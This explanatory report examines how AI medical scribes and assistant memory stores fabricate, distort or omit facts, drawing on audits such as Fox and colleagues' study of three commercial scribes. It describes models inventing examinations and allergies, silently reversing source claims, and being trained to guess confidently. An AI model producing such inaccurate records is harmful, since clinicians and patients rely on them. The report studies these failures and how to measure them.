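# Fabrication in machine-generated notes and summaries, and how invented facts persist once stored

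## What counts as fabrication in a machine-written note or memory

A language model is a program that generates text. Hospitals, companies, police forces and newsrooms use language models to write clinical notes, meeting minutes, incident reports and article summaries that their staff used to write. AI assistants also save short entries about their users for use in later conversations. Each of these texts stands in for a source record, which is the audio, transcript, conversation or document that the software worked from. Many people who rely on the text never see that record.

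A fabrication is a statement in a machine-written note or memory that nothing in the source record supports. Researchers often call it a hallucination, though some use that word more broadly. Fabrications tend to be specific and well phrased, which makes them hard to spot. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial ambient scribes, products that listen to a medical consultation and draft the clinical note. In one consultation, the patient's name was inaudible on the recording, and the draft note called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug that nobody had mentioned.

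### The path of a statement

Six steps lie between a remark and its later use.

1. Someone speaks or types, and a device or program captures the words. The result is the source record.
2. If the record is audio, speech recognition software transcribes it. A typed conversation skips this step.
3. A language model writes a summary of the text, or it extracts single statements worth keeping and words them.
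4. Software stores the result in a patient's file, a case file or an assistant's memory. A person may check it first.
5. Later, a reader opens the file, or software retrieves the stored statements that seem relevant to a new task.
6. The reader, or another model, reuses the statement to choose a treatment, draft a letter or answer a question.

O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, review the medical version of this path. A microphone picks up the consultation, speech recognition produces a speaker-separated transcript, a language model drafts the note, and the clinician reviews the draft before it enters the electronic record. They point out that transcription and summarizing each add a separate risk. In one test of speech recognition on dictated orthodontic records, a system changed an instruction to wear a facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least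 ten minutes. A perfect summary of that transcript would still contain the wrong instruction, so checking the note only against the transcript would miss the error.

AI assistants use the same process with fewer people involved. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which software picks out lasting facts about the user and notable events from the dialogue, stores them as plain text, and adds the relevant ones to the model's input when the user asks something new.

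### What a model does when it summarizes

Developers train a language model on large amounts of text to predict the next word from the words before it. To get a summary, software gives the model the transcript and an instruction, such as a request for a clinical note under set headings. The model then generates the note one word or part of a word at a time, each depending on the transcript, the instruction and the text generated so far.

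The transcript makes some words much more probable than others, but the model can still write things the speakers never said. Its weights, the numerical values that training adjusts, also affect every word choice. They carry patterns from a vast number of other documents, and one of those patterns is what a clinical note normally contains.

Extractive summarizing, an older method in which software selects whole sentences from the source, avoids part of this problem. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) consider it less prone to hallucination than abstractive summarizing, in which software rephrases the source, because rephrasing can introduce false information. An extractive summary can still mislead by leaving things out, but a reader can find each of its sentences in the source. Clinical notes and memory entries are mostly new wording, so a checker has to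 compare their meaning with the source.

### One consultation, several kinds of error

In this invented example, a woman of 58 phones her doctor about a dry cough that has lasted three weeks. She tells him that she has had no fever, that her mother had asthma, that penicillin gave her a rash as a child, and that she takes 10 mg of lisinopril a day. The doctor says that he would normally listen to her chest but cannot by phone, and that he will arrange a chest X-ray. Neither of them mentions that she takes the lisinopril for high blood pressure, or that the packet in her kitchen is labelled 20 mg.

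Software then drafts a note.

| Draft note | What the call contained | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| "Chest clear on listening." | No examination took place | Fabrication |
| "Reports fever." | She said she had no fever | Distortion: dropped negation |
| "History of asthma." | Her mother had asthma | Distortion: wrong person |
| "Chest X-ray done." | The doctor planned an X-ray | Distortion: plan recorded as event |
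| No entry on allergies | She described a reaction to penicillin | Omission |
| "Lisinopril 10 mg daily" | She gave this dose | Faithful, but untrue |
| "for high blood pressure." | Nobody gave a reason for the drug | Fabrication that happens to be true |

A distortion changes the meaning of something in the source record. An omission leaves out something important that the record contains. Fox and colleagues found errors similar to those above in notes from real products, although their test used no real patients. Two of the three scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. Other notes recorded an ECG as performed when the clinician still had to arrange it, attributed a grandmother's cancer to the patient's mother, or left out the patient's allergy status while recording a prescription.

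Every summary leaves things out, so the definition of an omission has to be limited to important facts. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of machine-written discharge instructions, counts a missing fact as an omission only if it is clinically salient and needed for safe and effective care. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* that a clinician reviewing a note can recognize a wrong statement on the page but has to recall a missing one, which becomes harder after several more appointments.

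A record can support a statement without containing its exact words, so paraphrases and plain inferences from the record are not fabrications. However, a statement may still be unsupported even if its wording appears in the transcript. In one of the consultations that Fox and colleagues used, the clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately replaced it with a wrist brace, yet notes from two products recorded the thumb splint as care the patient had received. Fox and colleagues could not place this error in any published category. Under the definitions here it is a distortion, because the notes took the thumb splint from the record but left out the clinician's retraction.

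Whether a detail counts as fabricated also depends on what the source record includes. If a patient says the pain began yesterday and the note gives a calendar date, that date is an invention unless the software had access to the date of the appointment. Some scribes also draw on the patient's existing file, so a detail missing from the conversation may have a legitimate source there.

Only the user's words should count as support for an entry about what the user has said, because a conversation with an assistant also includes the model's words. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the assistant mentions the user's friends Linda and Mark, the user replies with thanks to Linda and Joseph, and the system stores Mark. That name occurs in the conversation, but the user did not supply it.

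### Older and rival terms

The vocabulary comes partly from research on news summaries. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked annotators to mark every unsupported span in one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. The paper divided these spans into intrinsic hallucinations, which misuse material from the article, and extrinsic hallucinations, which add material from elsewhere. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One summary called him "Nigel", which is an extrinsic hallucination. Another described his likely rival, Sadiq Khan, as a former mayor. That error was intrinsic because the article mentioned both Khan and the office but did not support the claim that he had held it. Later writers, including Alansari and Luqman, define intrinsic errors more narrowly as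 contradictions of the source.

Other schemes classify these errors differently. Biro and colleagues sort scribe errors into omissions, additions, wrong output and misplaced or irrelevant text. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), who worked for a scribe vendor, divide hallucinations in clinical notes into four types. *TRUSTMEM* (Yang, Paul and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors in memory entries into omission, corruption and hallucination. The table gives the nearest equivalents.

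| Scheme | Fabrication | Distortion | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Extrinsic hallucination | Intrinsic hallucination | Outside the scheme |
| Biro and colleagues | Addition | Wrong output | Omission |
| Asgari and colleagues | Fabrication; unsupported cause | Negation; mixed-up context | Omission |
| Yang and colleagues | Hallucination | Corruption | Omission |

These terms fit only approximately, because Biro and colleagues' "addition" can cover remarks that are merely irrelevant, and Yang and colleagues' "corruption" includes damage to older entries during an update. Chen and colleagues' "memory hallucination" is broader still, covering fabrications, errors, conflicts and omissions. Two studies that report hallucinations may therefore have counted different things.

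### Faithfulness and truth

A text is faithful if it agrees with its source record and true if it agrees with the world, and it can be one without the other. In the invented consultation, "Lisinopril 10 mg daily" is faithful because the patient gave that dose, but untrue because she takes 20 mg. The words "for high blood pressure" are true, but the source record doesn't support them. If the note had given the dose as 20 mg, it would have been right by luck, and it would have hidden the patient's mistake about her own medicine, which the doctor needs to know about.

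Early researchers had not agreed on whether a summary may add true information that is missing from its source, according to Maynez and colleagues. One model in their study added the year 2016 to its summary of the mayoral election. The year was not in the article, but it was correct, and the journalist's own summary included it. Maynez and colleagues favoured tolerating additions that improve a summary and are correct in light of background knowledge.

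Accepting unsupported additions that happen to be true is reasonable for news, where a reader wants to learn about the event. It works badly for a clinical note or a police report, which also serves as evidence of who said and did what. In a note of a telephone call, "Chest clear on listening" might describe the patient's lungs correctly, but it would still record an examination that did not happen. A later reader also cannot tell which additions are correct.

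### Memory stores and model weights

A memory store is a collection of text entries that an AI system writes, keeps outside the model, and later reads back. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) treats explicit reading and writing as the defining feature of such external memory, and notes that its contents can change between sessions without retraining the model. An entry might be "User is allergic to penicillin." In the most common design, software represents each entry as a point in a mathematical space where similar meanings lie close together. When the user asks about antibiotics months later, the software finds the entries nearest to the question and copies them into the model's input.

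No single line in a model's weights contains the fact that penicillin is an antibiotic; the fact is spread across many numerical values. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) contrasts memory in visible, editable units with memory in a model's parameters (its weights). Weights can be edited, but Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, describe such changes as harder to localize. They rate external stores as the strongest option for tracing, controlling and deleting information, and weights as the weakest for auditing and deletion.

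The advantage depends on what the store keeps. Anyone with access can read "User is allergic to penicillin" and delete it, but they can't tell from the sentence alone whether the user ever said so. To check, they need provenance, a stored link from the statement to the part of the source record it came from, such as a message on a particular date. Some systems also discard earlier values. *LEDGER* (2026), an evaluation of memory under changing facts, describes how Mem0, a widely studied memory system, overwrites entries in place when it updates them.

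### Why a stored error differs from a wrong answer

A wrong answer in a chat appears beneath the question, and the person who asked may know the subject well enough to object. If nobody saves the answer, its influence may end with the conversation, but a stored error reaches readers who did not see the original exchange.

The doctor in the invented consultation would probably strike out "Chest clear on listening" if he read the draft carefully that afternoon, because he knows he did not examine anyone. A colleague who opens the file six months later would take the line for an examination finding and might compare her own findings with it. Asgari and colleagues warn that when a note contradicts itself, readers without the full consultation may struggle to tell which statement is true. She may have no recording to check, because according to O'Kane and colleagues, products differ in whether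 they keep audio and transcripts, and automatic deletion is preferred where appropriate.

The later reader can also be software. Yang and colleagues observe that a system may retrieve a flawed memory entry repeatedly. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) write more broadly in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* that errors in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, can carry over from step to step and accumulate. The final answer may then not show where the fault began. Chen and colleagues therefore separate memory errors, which arise when a system stores, updates or retrieves information, from generation errors, which arise when the model writes its answer. A wrong answer can result from misstating a correct entry or from accurately repeating a false one.

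Reuse also changes what counts as the source. Suppose software drafts a referral letter from the patient's file and writes, "Examination in March found the chest clear." The letter matches the note, so checking one against the other would find no error. Comparing the letter with the recording of the telephone call would expose the error, if the recording had been kept.

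## How a system comes to write something its source does not contain

Unsupported statements first appear either when software transcribes speech or when a language model writes a note from the transcript. Researchers have tested some of the causes in controlled experiments. For others, the evidence consists of faulty notes and reasonable guesses about what produced each error. Most of what outsiders know about commercial scribes rests on this weaker evidence, because auditors can compare a product's input with its output but cannot observe the steps between them.

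### Errors in the transcript

A speech recognizer sometimes replaces a word with one that sounds similar. Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, report that the scribe in their Amsterdam hospital turned pantoprazole, which reduces stomach acid, into "plantenzorg", Dutch for "plant care", and the heart drug nebivolol into "patient rapporteert geen lol", or "patient reports no fun". The recognizer may have produced "geen lol" from the drug's name, and the model writing the note may then have added "patient reports", as it would for a complaint. This is a guess, but it would explain how a recognition error became a statement attributed to the patient.

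A mistaken drug name in a medication list is harder to spot than plant care, which a doctor would probably notice. Fox and colleagues found a note in which Cetraben, a skin moisturizer, had become cetirizine, an antihistamine taken by mouth. The product worked from audio, so the error could have come from either the speech recognizer or the language model.

Speech recognizers also produce text when nobody is speaking. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues reported an early large study of this problem in OpenAI's Whisper. They used interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut nearly 40 hours of recordings into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and ran them through Whisper twice in April and May 2023. Because invented text usually changed between runs, they looked for segments where the two transcripts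 differed and were longer than a human transcript, then checked those by hand.

Whisper invented phrases or sentences in 187 segments, or 1.4%. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", and a transcript added an instruction about combining softened butter in a large mixing bowl. Other transcripts ended by thanking the audience for watching. The researchers judged the invention harmful in 38% of the affected transcripts, for example because it described violence or attributed an illness to someone. Their method missed any invention that was the same in both transcriptions, so the true rate was probably higher.

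These figures describe Whisper in early 2023. When Koenecke and colleagues repeated the test that December, Whisper still invented text for only 12 of the 187 segments. They found no comparable inventions when they ran the same segments through recognizers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, and they concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. The comparison favoured the other recognizers, because the researchers had chosen segments on which Whisper had failed. Later evidence contradicts that conclusion. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech, three recognizers from other developers wrote text for 25% to 29% of files that contained only noise.

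Silence seems to make inventions more likely. The invention rate in the 2023 tests was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia, who pause more, and 1.2% for the other speakers. Segments with a larger share of silence or background noise were also more likely to contain inventions. Researchers have since tested this directly by giving Whisper recordings with no speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, a preprint from a company researcher, found that Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room noise, 97.0% of 600 clips of music and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds.

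Other studies of the same model give different rates. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.88%. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a rate of 40.3% from *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański and colleagues, 2025). The studies used different sounds, and clip length also affects the result. None of these percentages is an error rate for ordinary conversation. Zolkepli searched existing recordings and found clear failures in 2.94% of clips from meetings and 0.01% of clips of carefully prepared read speech.

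Whisper's design explains the fabrication. Its encoder turns sound into numbers, and its decoder writes text from them much as a language model would. When the sound carries little information, the decoder writes phrases that were common in its training data. Experiments that alter the model support this account. Aparin and colleagues cut the fabrication rate on non-speech clips from 86.88% to 27.33% by adjusting the encoder's internal activity, and *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80% from another targeted change.

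Suppressing text can also remove words that were actually spoken. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper that other developers had trained on extra non-speech audio. It wrote words for only 16.7% of the room-noise clips, but it recovered only 41.1% of the phrases actually spoken in the test audio, compared with 69.8% for the model it was based on. In a medical note, that would replace some fabrications with omissions. Zolkepli then trained models on both non-speech audio and computer-generated speech containing the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best of them wrote words for 2.4% of the room-noise clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases.

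### What training rewards

Developers can teach a model to summarize by training it on documents paired with summaries that people wrote, known as reference summaries. Training adjusts the model's weights to make each reference summary more probable given its document. The journalist's summary of the London mayoral story, mentioned earlier, gave the year 2016 although the article did not. From that pair, a model can only learn to supply the year from background knowledge, and training on many such pairs would lead it to add such details regularly.

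This account is a plausible inference. A direct test would be to train one model on pairs with such additions and another on the same pairs without them. The nearest evidence is a finding by Gekhman and colleagues, cited in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), that further training on new information first lowered hallucination rates and later raised them.

Kalai and colleagues make a different argument about training, based on how developers score answers. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can gain a point but cannot lose one.

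Suppose a patient's answer about allergies is hard to hear, and a model has a 30% chance of naming the right drug. A guess earns 0.3 points on average, while "not stated" earns zero. The guess would still be worth making at a 5% chance. Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and telling the model the penalty in advance. If *t* is the confidence that the developer wants before the model answers, the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*). A model with probability *p* of being right then expects

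*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering. This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. The table shows the average score for a guess, and "not stated" scores zero throughout.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
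| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit. They also asked one model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

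The scoring argument is mathematically sound for answers to questions, but whether it extends to notes depends on how the notes are graded. A grader who checks every line against the transcript would penalize a guessed allergy, while one who counts completed fields would reward it. Fox and colleagues found that none of the vendor evaluations they reviewed had published its full method, so outsiders cannot tell whether a given scribe's developers encouraged guessing.

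Researchers also disagree about how far better scoring could help. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues respond that a system could avoid it by answering a fixed set of questions and otherwise saying that it does not know. A scribe can do something similar by leaving a field blank.

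### Expectation against evidence

A model may also write what it has learned to expect when the source contains something else. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 940 pairs of short documents. Each document presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study, and the two documents in a pair differed only in that claim. One claim agreed with what models have generally learned, and the other contradicted it. The researchers had 22 models and training versions summarize both documents, and another language model judged whether each summary reported the claim as written.

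When asked directly for a summary, all the models were less faithful to the versions that contradicted their training than to the other versions, by between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points. The rest of each document stayed the same, so this is good experimental evidence that a model's expectations can override its source. On political, historical and scientific questions without a settled answer, where the models had no firm expectations, at least 86.6% of every model's direct summaries were faithful.

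The gap combines several behaviours, so its size should be interpreted with care. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the widest gap, but on documents with unsafe or biased claims it refused to write a summary in 46.6% of cases, which a user would notice. It reversed the claim without warning in only 1.3% of cases, compared with 46.9% for one version of Tulu-3, an openly available model. Many of the claims were deliberately false or offensive, so the percentages do not apply to ordinary consultations.

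The errors Zahraei and colleagues measured are distortions, because they changed content that was present in the document. The same tendency may also lead models to add expected details that nobody mentioned, but this is inferred only from examples. Fox and colleagues found a note stating that a patient's symptoms affected sleep, which the consultation never mentioned. In another consultation, the clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded that the patient had received this advice during the present appointment. Meijer and de Jong once found "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiology draft after a patient had described being treated for cancer. All three statements would be normal in some medical note, but a habit of guessing would also produce them, so these examples don't show whether the models were adding what they expected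 or just guessing.

### Headings that call for content

Clinical notes usually have set headings, and a heading makes certain text more likely to follow. Telephone consultations are a useful case because the clinician cannot see or touch the patient. The invented examinations that Fox and colleagues found came from two of the three products and ten consultations. The transcript of each consultation shows that no examination took place. One clinician said they would normally examine the patient at that point but could not, yet the note had a physical examination section that described the patient's rash.

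When a patient describes a rash, the model probably records it first in the history and then again under "Examination" as the clinician's observation. In the notes it was trained on, findings almost always follow that heading, and the transcript contains something that resembles one. A similar process may explain why one note listed a temperature the patient took at home among the measurements made at the appointment. That note also changed the value to 13.7°C, which is implausibly low.

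Under the earlier definitions, the rash is a distortion because the patient did describe it, while "Chest clear on listening" in the invented consultation is a fabrication. The heading could lead to either error, depending on whether the conversation contains anything to put under it.

The remaining product also wrote its notes from templates, yet Fox and colleagues found no invented examinations in its notes of telephone consultations. Instead, it left out the diagnosis the clinician had given the patient, with both templates they tried. The format of a note therefore seems to influence its errors, but a template does not have to lead to an invented examination. Fox and colleagues did not test the effect of format directly by removing the examination heading and running the same calls again. They also could not say how many telephone consultations produced notes without an invented examination,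 because their collection did not reliably label which consultations were remote.

### How people talk

Speakers correct themselves, consider options aloud and answer questions with a single word. A system writing a note has to turn all of this into plain statements, and the words that change the meaning are often short.

In the thumb splint case described earlier, the clinician's correction was "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm" (a spica is a type of splint). One note recorded "Thumb spica applied". Mishearing cannot explain this error in both products, because one of them received only a written transcript, which included the correction. One possible reason is that the name of a treatment strongly suggests an entry in the plan, while the correction depends on a few informal words around the name. All the examples come from a single consultation, so they show that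 the error occurs but not how often.

Notes can also record plans and options as completed actions. Fox and colleagues found a note in which a choice between two antibiotics became two issued prescriptions. In another of their examples, a patient recalled a diabetes test result of about 7.7%, but the note dropped "about" and gave the result as 7.0%.

A negation is just as easy to lose or add. In *Beyond human ears*, Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025) describe a case in which older dictation software changed "normal vascular flow" to "no vascular flow", which led to an unnecessary procedure. The meaning can also be reversed after transcription. In one consultation in Fox and colleagues' audit, the patient reported inflamed knees and the examination found swelling and redness, but the note recorded that the patient denied both. Clinical notes often list symptoms that a patient denies, which may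 have made that wording more likely.

An accurate summary also depends on knowing who spoke. According to Topaz and colleagues, current scribes have trouble telling speakers apart and may attribute a patient's words to the clinician. Attributing a "no" to the wrong person can reverse the answer to a question. If the transcript has the wrong speaker label, the language model may summarize it accurately and still produce a false note.

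The evidence for all these explanations comes from examples. Researchers could test the explanations by removing a retraction from a transcript, or swapping its speaker labels, and seeing how the note changes.

### Names and dates the software never had

Some notes need information that the conversation does not contain. The scribes that Fox and colleagues tested had no access to a patient file, and they often made up a name when it was inaudible, or the patient's sex when nobody had mentioned it. One note described a man who gave his name as John Smith as "a 32-year-old woman". The products that worked from audio all invented details about identity, but so did the one that worked from written transcripts, so poor sound is only part of the cause.

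The software made similar mistakes with dates. In one note, it changed "yesterday" to August 9, 2026, because it counted back from the day the researchers ran the test, a method that would often work at a real appointment. In another, it changed "last December" to December 2025, although the patient's stated age contradicted that year.

Kalai and colleagues suggest that models do badly with names and birthdays because nothing else in the text predicts them, so a model has to have seen the particular fact. They calculate that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. That result concerns facts a model tries to recall. A scribe is worse off when a name is inaudible, because it has neither a pattern to follow nor a fact to recall.

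Access to the patient's file would fill many of these gaps. Meijer and de Jong describe how a scribe connected to the file can match a spoken "diuretic" to a prescription for furosemide, 20 mg once daily. They think notes improve as the software receives more context, but they did not compare notes written with and without the file. The file can also be out of date, and the note would then state an old dose that nobody mentioned in the consultation. Fox and colleagues counted invented names but not how often a product left a gap or marked a name as unknown, so their examples show what can happen when context is missing without giving a rate.

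### Longer inputs and reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering. This helps with mathematics, but it does not reliably make summaries more faithful. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, Yuan and Zhang (2025) compared three reasoning models (o1, o3 and GPT-5) with GPT-4.1, a standard model, on eight collections of texts, including news, chat conversations, scientific papers and book chapters. They also tried eight ways of prompting GPT-4.1 to work in stages, such as picking out key sentences first or revising its own draft.

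GPT-5 scored best on two automatic measures of agreement with the source, and the three reasoning models did especially well on longer texts. The prompted methods often did no better than a simple request for a summary, and sometimes did worse. Letting a reasoning model think longer did not reliably improve its summaries and could make them less faithful. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4.1 in more than its reasoning, so the comparison cannot show that reasoning caused the gain. These models have also since been superseded.

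Yuan and Zhang also found that methods whose summaries were closer in meaning to the human-written references tended to agree less with the source (a correlation of −0.685). This could be because some references contained facts from outside the source, but they did not test this explanation.

Other experiments are less favourable to reasoning. When Zahraei and colleagues told Llama-3.1-70B to reason before summarizing, its share of faithful summaries fell from 69.6% to 54.3% on documents that contradicted its training. Models in this study sometimes reasoned that a document was misinformation and so should not be reported. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that small reasoning models tend to be less faithful to a supplied text when answering questions about it. Their reasoning contained more unsupported statements than their final answers, and a system that stores the reasoning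 as well as the answer would keep those statements too.

There is less evidence about very long inputs. The longest texts in Yuan and Zhang's study averaged about 6,500 tokens (words or parts of words), and the transcript of a long meeting can exceed that. They also did not move the same fact between the beginning, middle and end of a document, so their results do not show whether models misreport details from some parts of a long record more than from others.

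### Why the result reads as confident

A language model selects each word according to its probability, but the note contains only the word. A drug name selected at 40% probability looks the same as one selected at 99%. Similar information is lost one step earlier if the recognizer passes on its transcript as plain text, because the language model then receives "plantenzorg" with no sign that the sound was unclear.

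Some of the lost information exists inside the software. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models can judge reasonably well how likely they are to be right on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Aparin and colleagues could tell from Whisper's internal activity whether it was inventing text. These signals have limits because, as Alansari and Luqman point out, a model can be confidently wrong. A note could still show them, for example by marking doubtful words, but ordinary prose leaves them out unless the model writes "possibly" or "inaudible".

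Training can discourage hedging. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent text to hedged text, so models learn to produce more of it. Zahraei and colleagues measured a related effect in Tulu-3 before and after a stage of training on preferred and rejected answers. For documents with unsafe or biased claims, the share of summaries that silently reversed a claim rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while the share that added a hedge rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

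Fox and colleagues describe a consultation about chest pain in which the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the software's note recorded a definite aspirin allergy. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so the note could lead a doctor to withhold it. Recording the answer as inaudible would have prompted someone to ask again.

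## How often AI medical scribes get the record wrong

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of machine-written medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published hallucination rates. Part of the spread comes from studies counting different units. A study may report the share of sentences, notes or products with an error, and the same notes will give a much lower figure by sentence than by note. Researchers also disagree about which departures from the source record are serious enough to count.

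Medical scribes are still the best-measured case, because several teams have compared scribes' notes with recordings or transcripts of the same consultations.

### An audit of three products

Fox and colleagues published the most detailed audit in August 2026. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. British doctors and actors playing patients recorded 57 of the consultations, 45 were simulated American outpatient visits, and the team wrote the other 40. One product wrote up each consultation in two templates, which brought the total to 565 notes.

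Language models did most of the checking. Claude Opus 5 went through every note 12 times, looking for one particular kind of error in each of the first 11 passes and for any other errors in the last. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them as important enough to pursue. Opus 5 and a model from another developer, GPT-5.5, then reviewed each of these candidates against the full note and transcript. Both were instructed to reject a candidate if they could defend doing so. When they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided. After this review, 618 candidates remained, about one in ten.

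These 618 verified errors appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Some of the errors are duplicates, because two passes could report the same mistake, but this does not affect the share of notes with errors. Fox and colleagues estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors, although another way of grouping them gives between 352 and 529.

The largest group, with 111 findings, concerned allergies and medicines. In one consultation the doctor allowed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note recorded half that dose. Another note listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned, instead of the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps. Invented names and sexes made up the next largest group, with 93 findings.

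The 31.3% figure includes errors of every kind, not just fabrications. Fox and colleagues classed 33.5% of the findings as wrong output, 29.3% as additions and 23.1% as omissions, with the rest misplaced or unclassified. Some of the additions are distortions, such as a patient's description of a rash rewritten as an examination finding. Fox and colleagues do not report how many notes contained a fabrication in the narrower sense used here.

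None of the products had a patient file to draw on, so Fox and colleagues also recalculated the share of notes with a verified error. It fell to 27.3% without the invented identities, and to 24.8% without the invented dates as well. This adjustment generously assumes that a file would prevent every error of those two kinds and introduce no new ones, which nobody tested.

The rate also depends on the mix of consultations. It was 43.4% for the British recordings but 13.5% for ten consultations that one author wrote without knowing which errors the team was trying to provoke. The three products' rates ranged from 21.3% to 42.3%, but this is not a fair comparison because the product with the lowest rate received written transcripts while the other two worked from audio.

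None of the consultations involved a real patient, and all were in English. Real appointments are often longer and messier, and Fox and colleagues did not test hospital notes or specialist dictation. Their employer, Composo, sells tools for evaluating AI output, so it stands to gain if buyers take such errors seriously, although it does not sell any of the scribes in the study. They released their prompts, findings and code but withheld the product names and the notes, so other researchers can repeat the method but cannot check the figures for a particular product.

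### What clinicians thought of the findings

Because language models had both proposed and verified the errors, Fox and colleagues asked two clinicians to check samples. A physician who co-wrote the paper judged 30 items without knowing which ones the models had accepted as errors, and confirmed 20 of the 21 accepted errors. A clinician with no other role in the study then judged 16 different items and confirmed all 12 accepted errors. The samples were small, and the confidence intervals for the two agreement rates extend down to about 76% and 77%, but the results suggest that most of the verified errors were real.

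The clinicians also reviewed 13 errors that the models had rejected, nine in the larger sample and four in the smaller one, and judged them all to be genuine failures. In one case, a doctor had explained that a rash is a warning sign of meningitis if it does not fade under pressure. The note recorded this as though the doctor had seen such a rash, although the patient's rash did fade.

All 13 came from a group of 1,697 candidates that the models had rated as highly important but rejected, so they do not represent the thousands of less important rejections. But if many of the 1,697 were real errors, the audit missed many serious ones.

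The clinicians may simply have tended to agree when shown a possible error, which would be a less worrying explanation. Together they accepted 45 of the 46 they saw. The samples contained no deliberately false claims of error, which would have revealed such a tendency. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### How the review standard changes the rate

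Fox and colleagues also measured how much their own instructions had influenced the result. They had Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, containing 1,295 candidate errors. The model, evidence and settings stayed the same, but the new instruction told the model to accept anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The table calls this instruction "inclusive" and the original "strict".

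| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidate errors accepted | Notes with at least one accepted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 alone | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 settling disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Opus 5 alone | Inclusive | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing only the instruction raised the share of accepted candidates from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the instruction, an auditor could have reported errors in 28% or 97% of these notes. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 flagged twice as many notes as Opus 5.

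Neither extreme can be taken as the true rate, because there was no independent list of errors to compare with. The inclusive review accepted every error that the original, strict panel had accepted and added 889 more. Both therefore counted the clearest errors, but they differed in how many others they treated as worth reporting. For example, when the candidate error was text under the wrong heading, the strict panel accepted 4.3% of cases and the inclusive review accepted 88.5%. A doctor might well want a symptom moved to the correct section without thinking that the note had misstated anything.

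Strict review also confirms some kinds of error more readily than others, so the audit is better evidence about fabrications than about omissions. Across the whole audit, the panel accepted 32.2% of candidates involving a wrong dose or measurement and 24.6% of those involving fabricated content, but only 6.1% of omissions. Deciding that a note should have mentioned something takes more judgement than checking whether a drug appears in a transcript. The panel also rejected some omissions because the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. This was the reason for rejecting 10 of 40 omissions that another model pass re-examined.

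This helps explain why published audits differ on which errors are most common. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in Fox and colleagues' audit, but 54% and 83% for the two products that Biro and colleagues tested with human reviewers. The same people reviewed both products, so the gap between those two figures shows that products do differ. But a reviewer who looks for what is missing from a note will also find more omissions than a panel that requires proof of each one.

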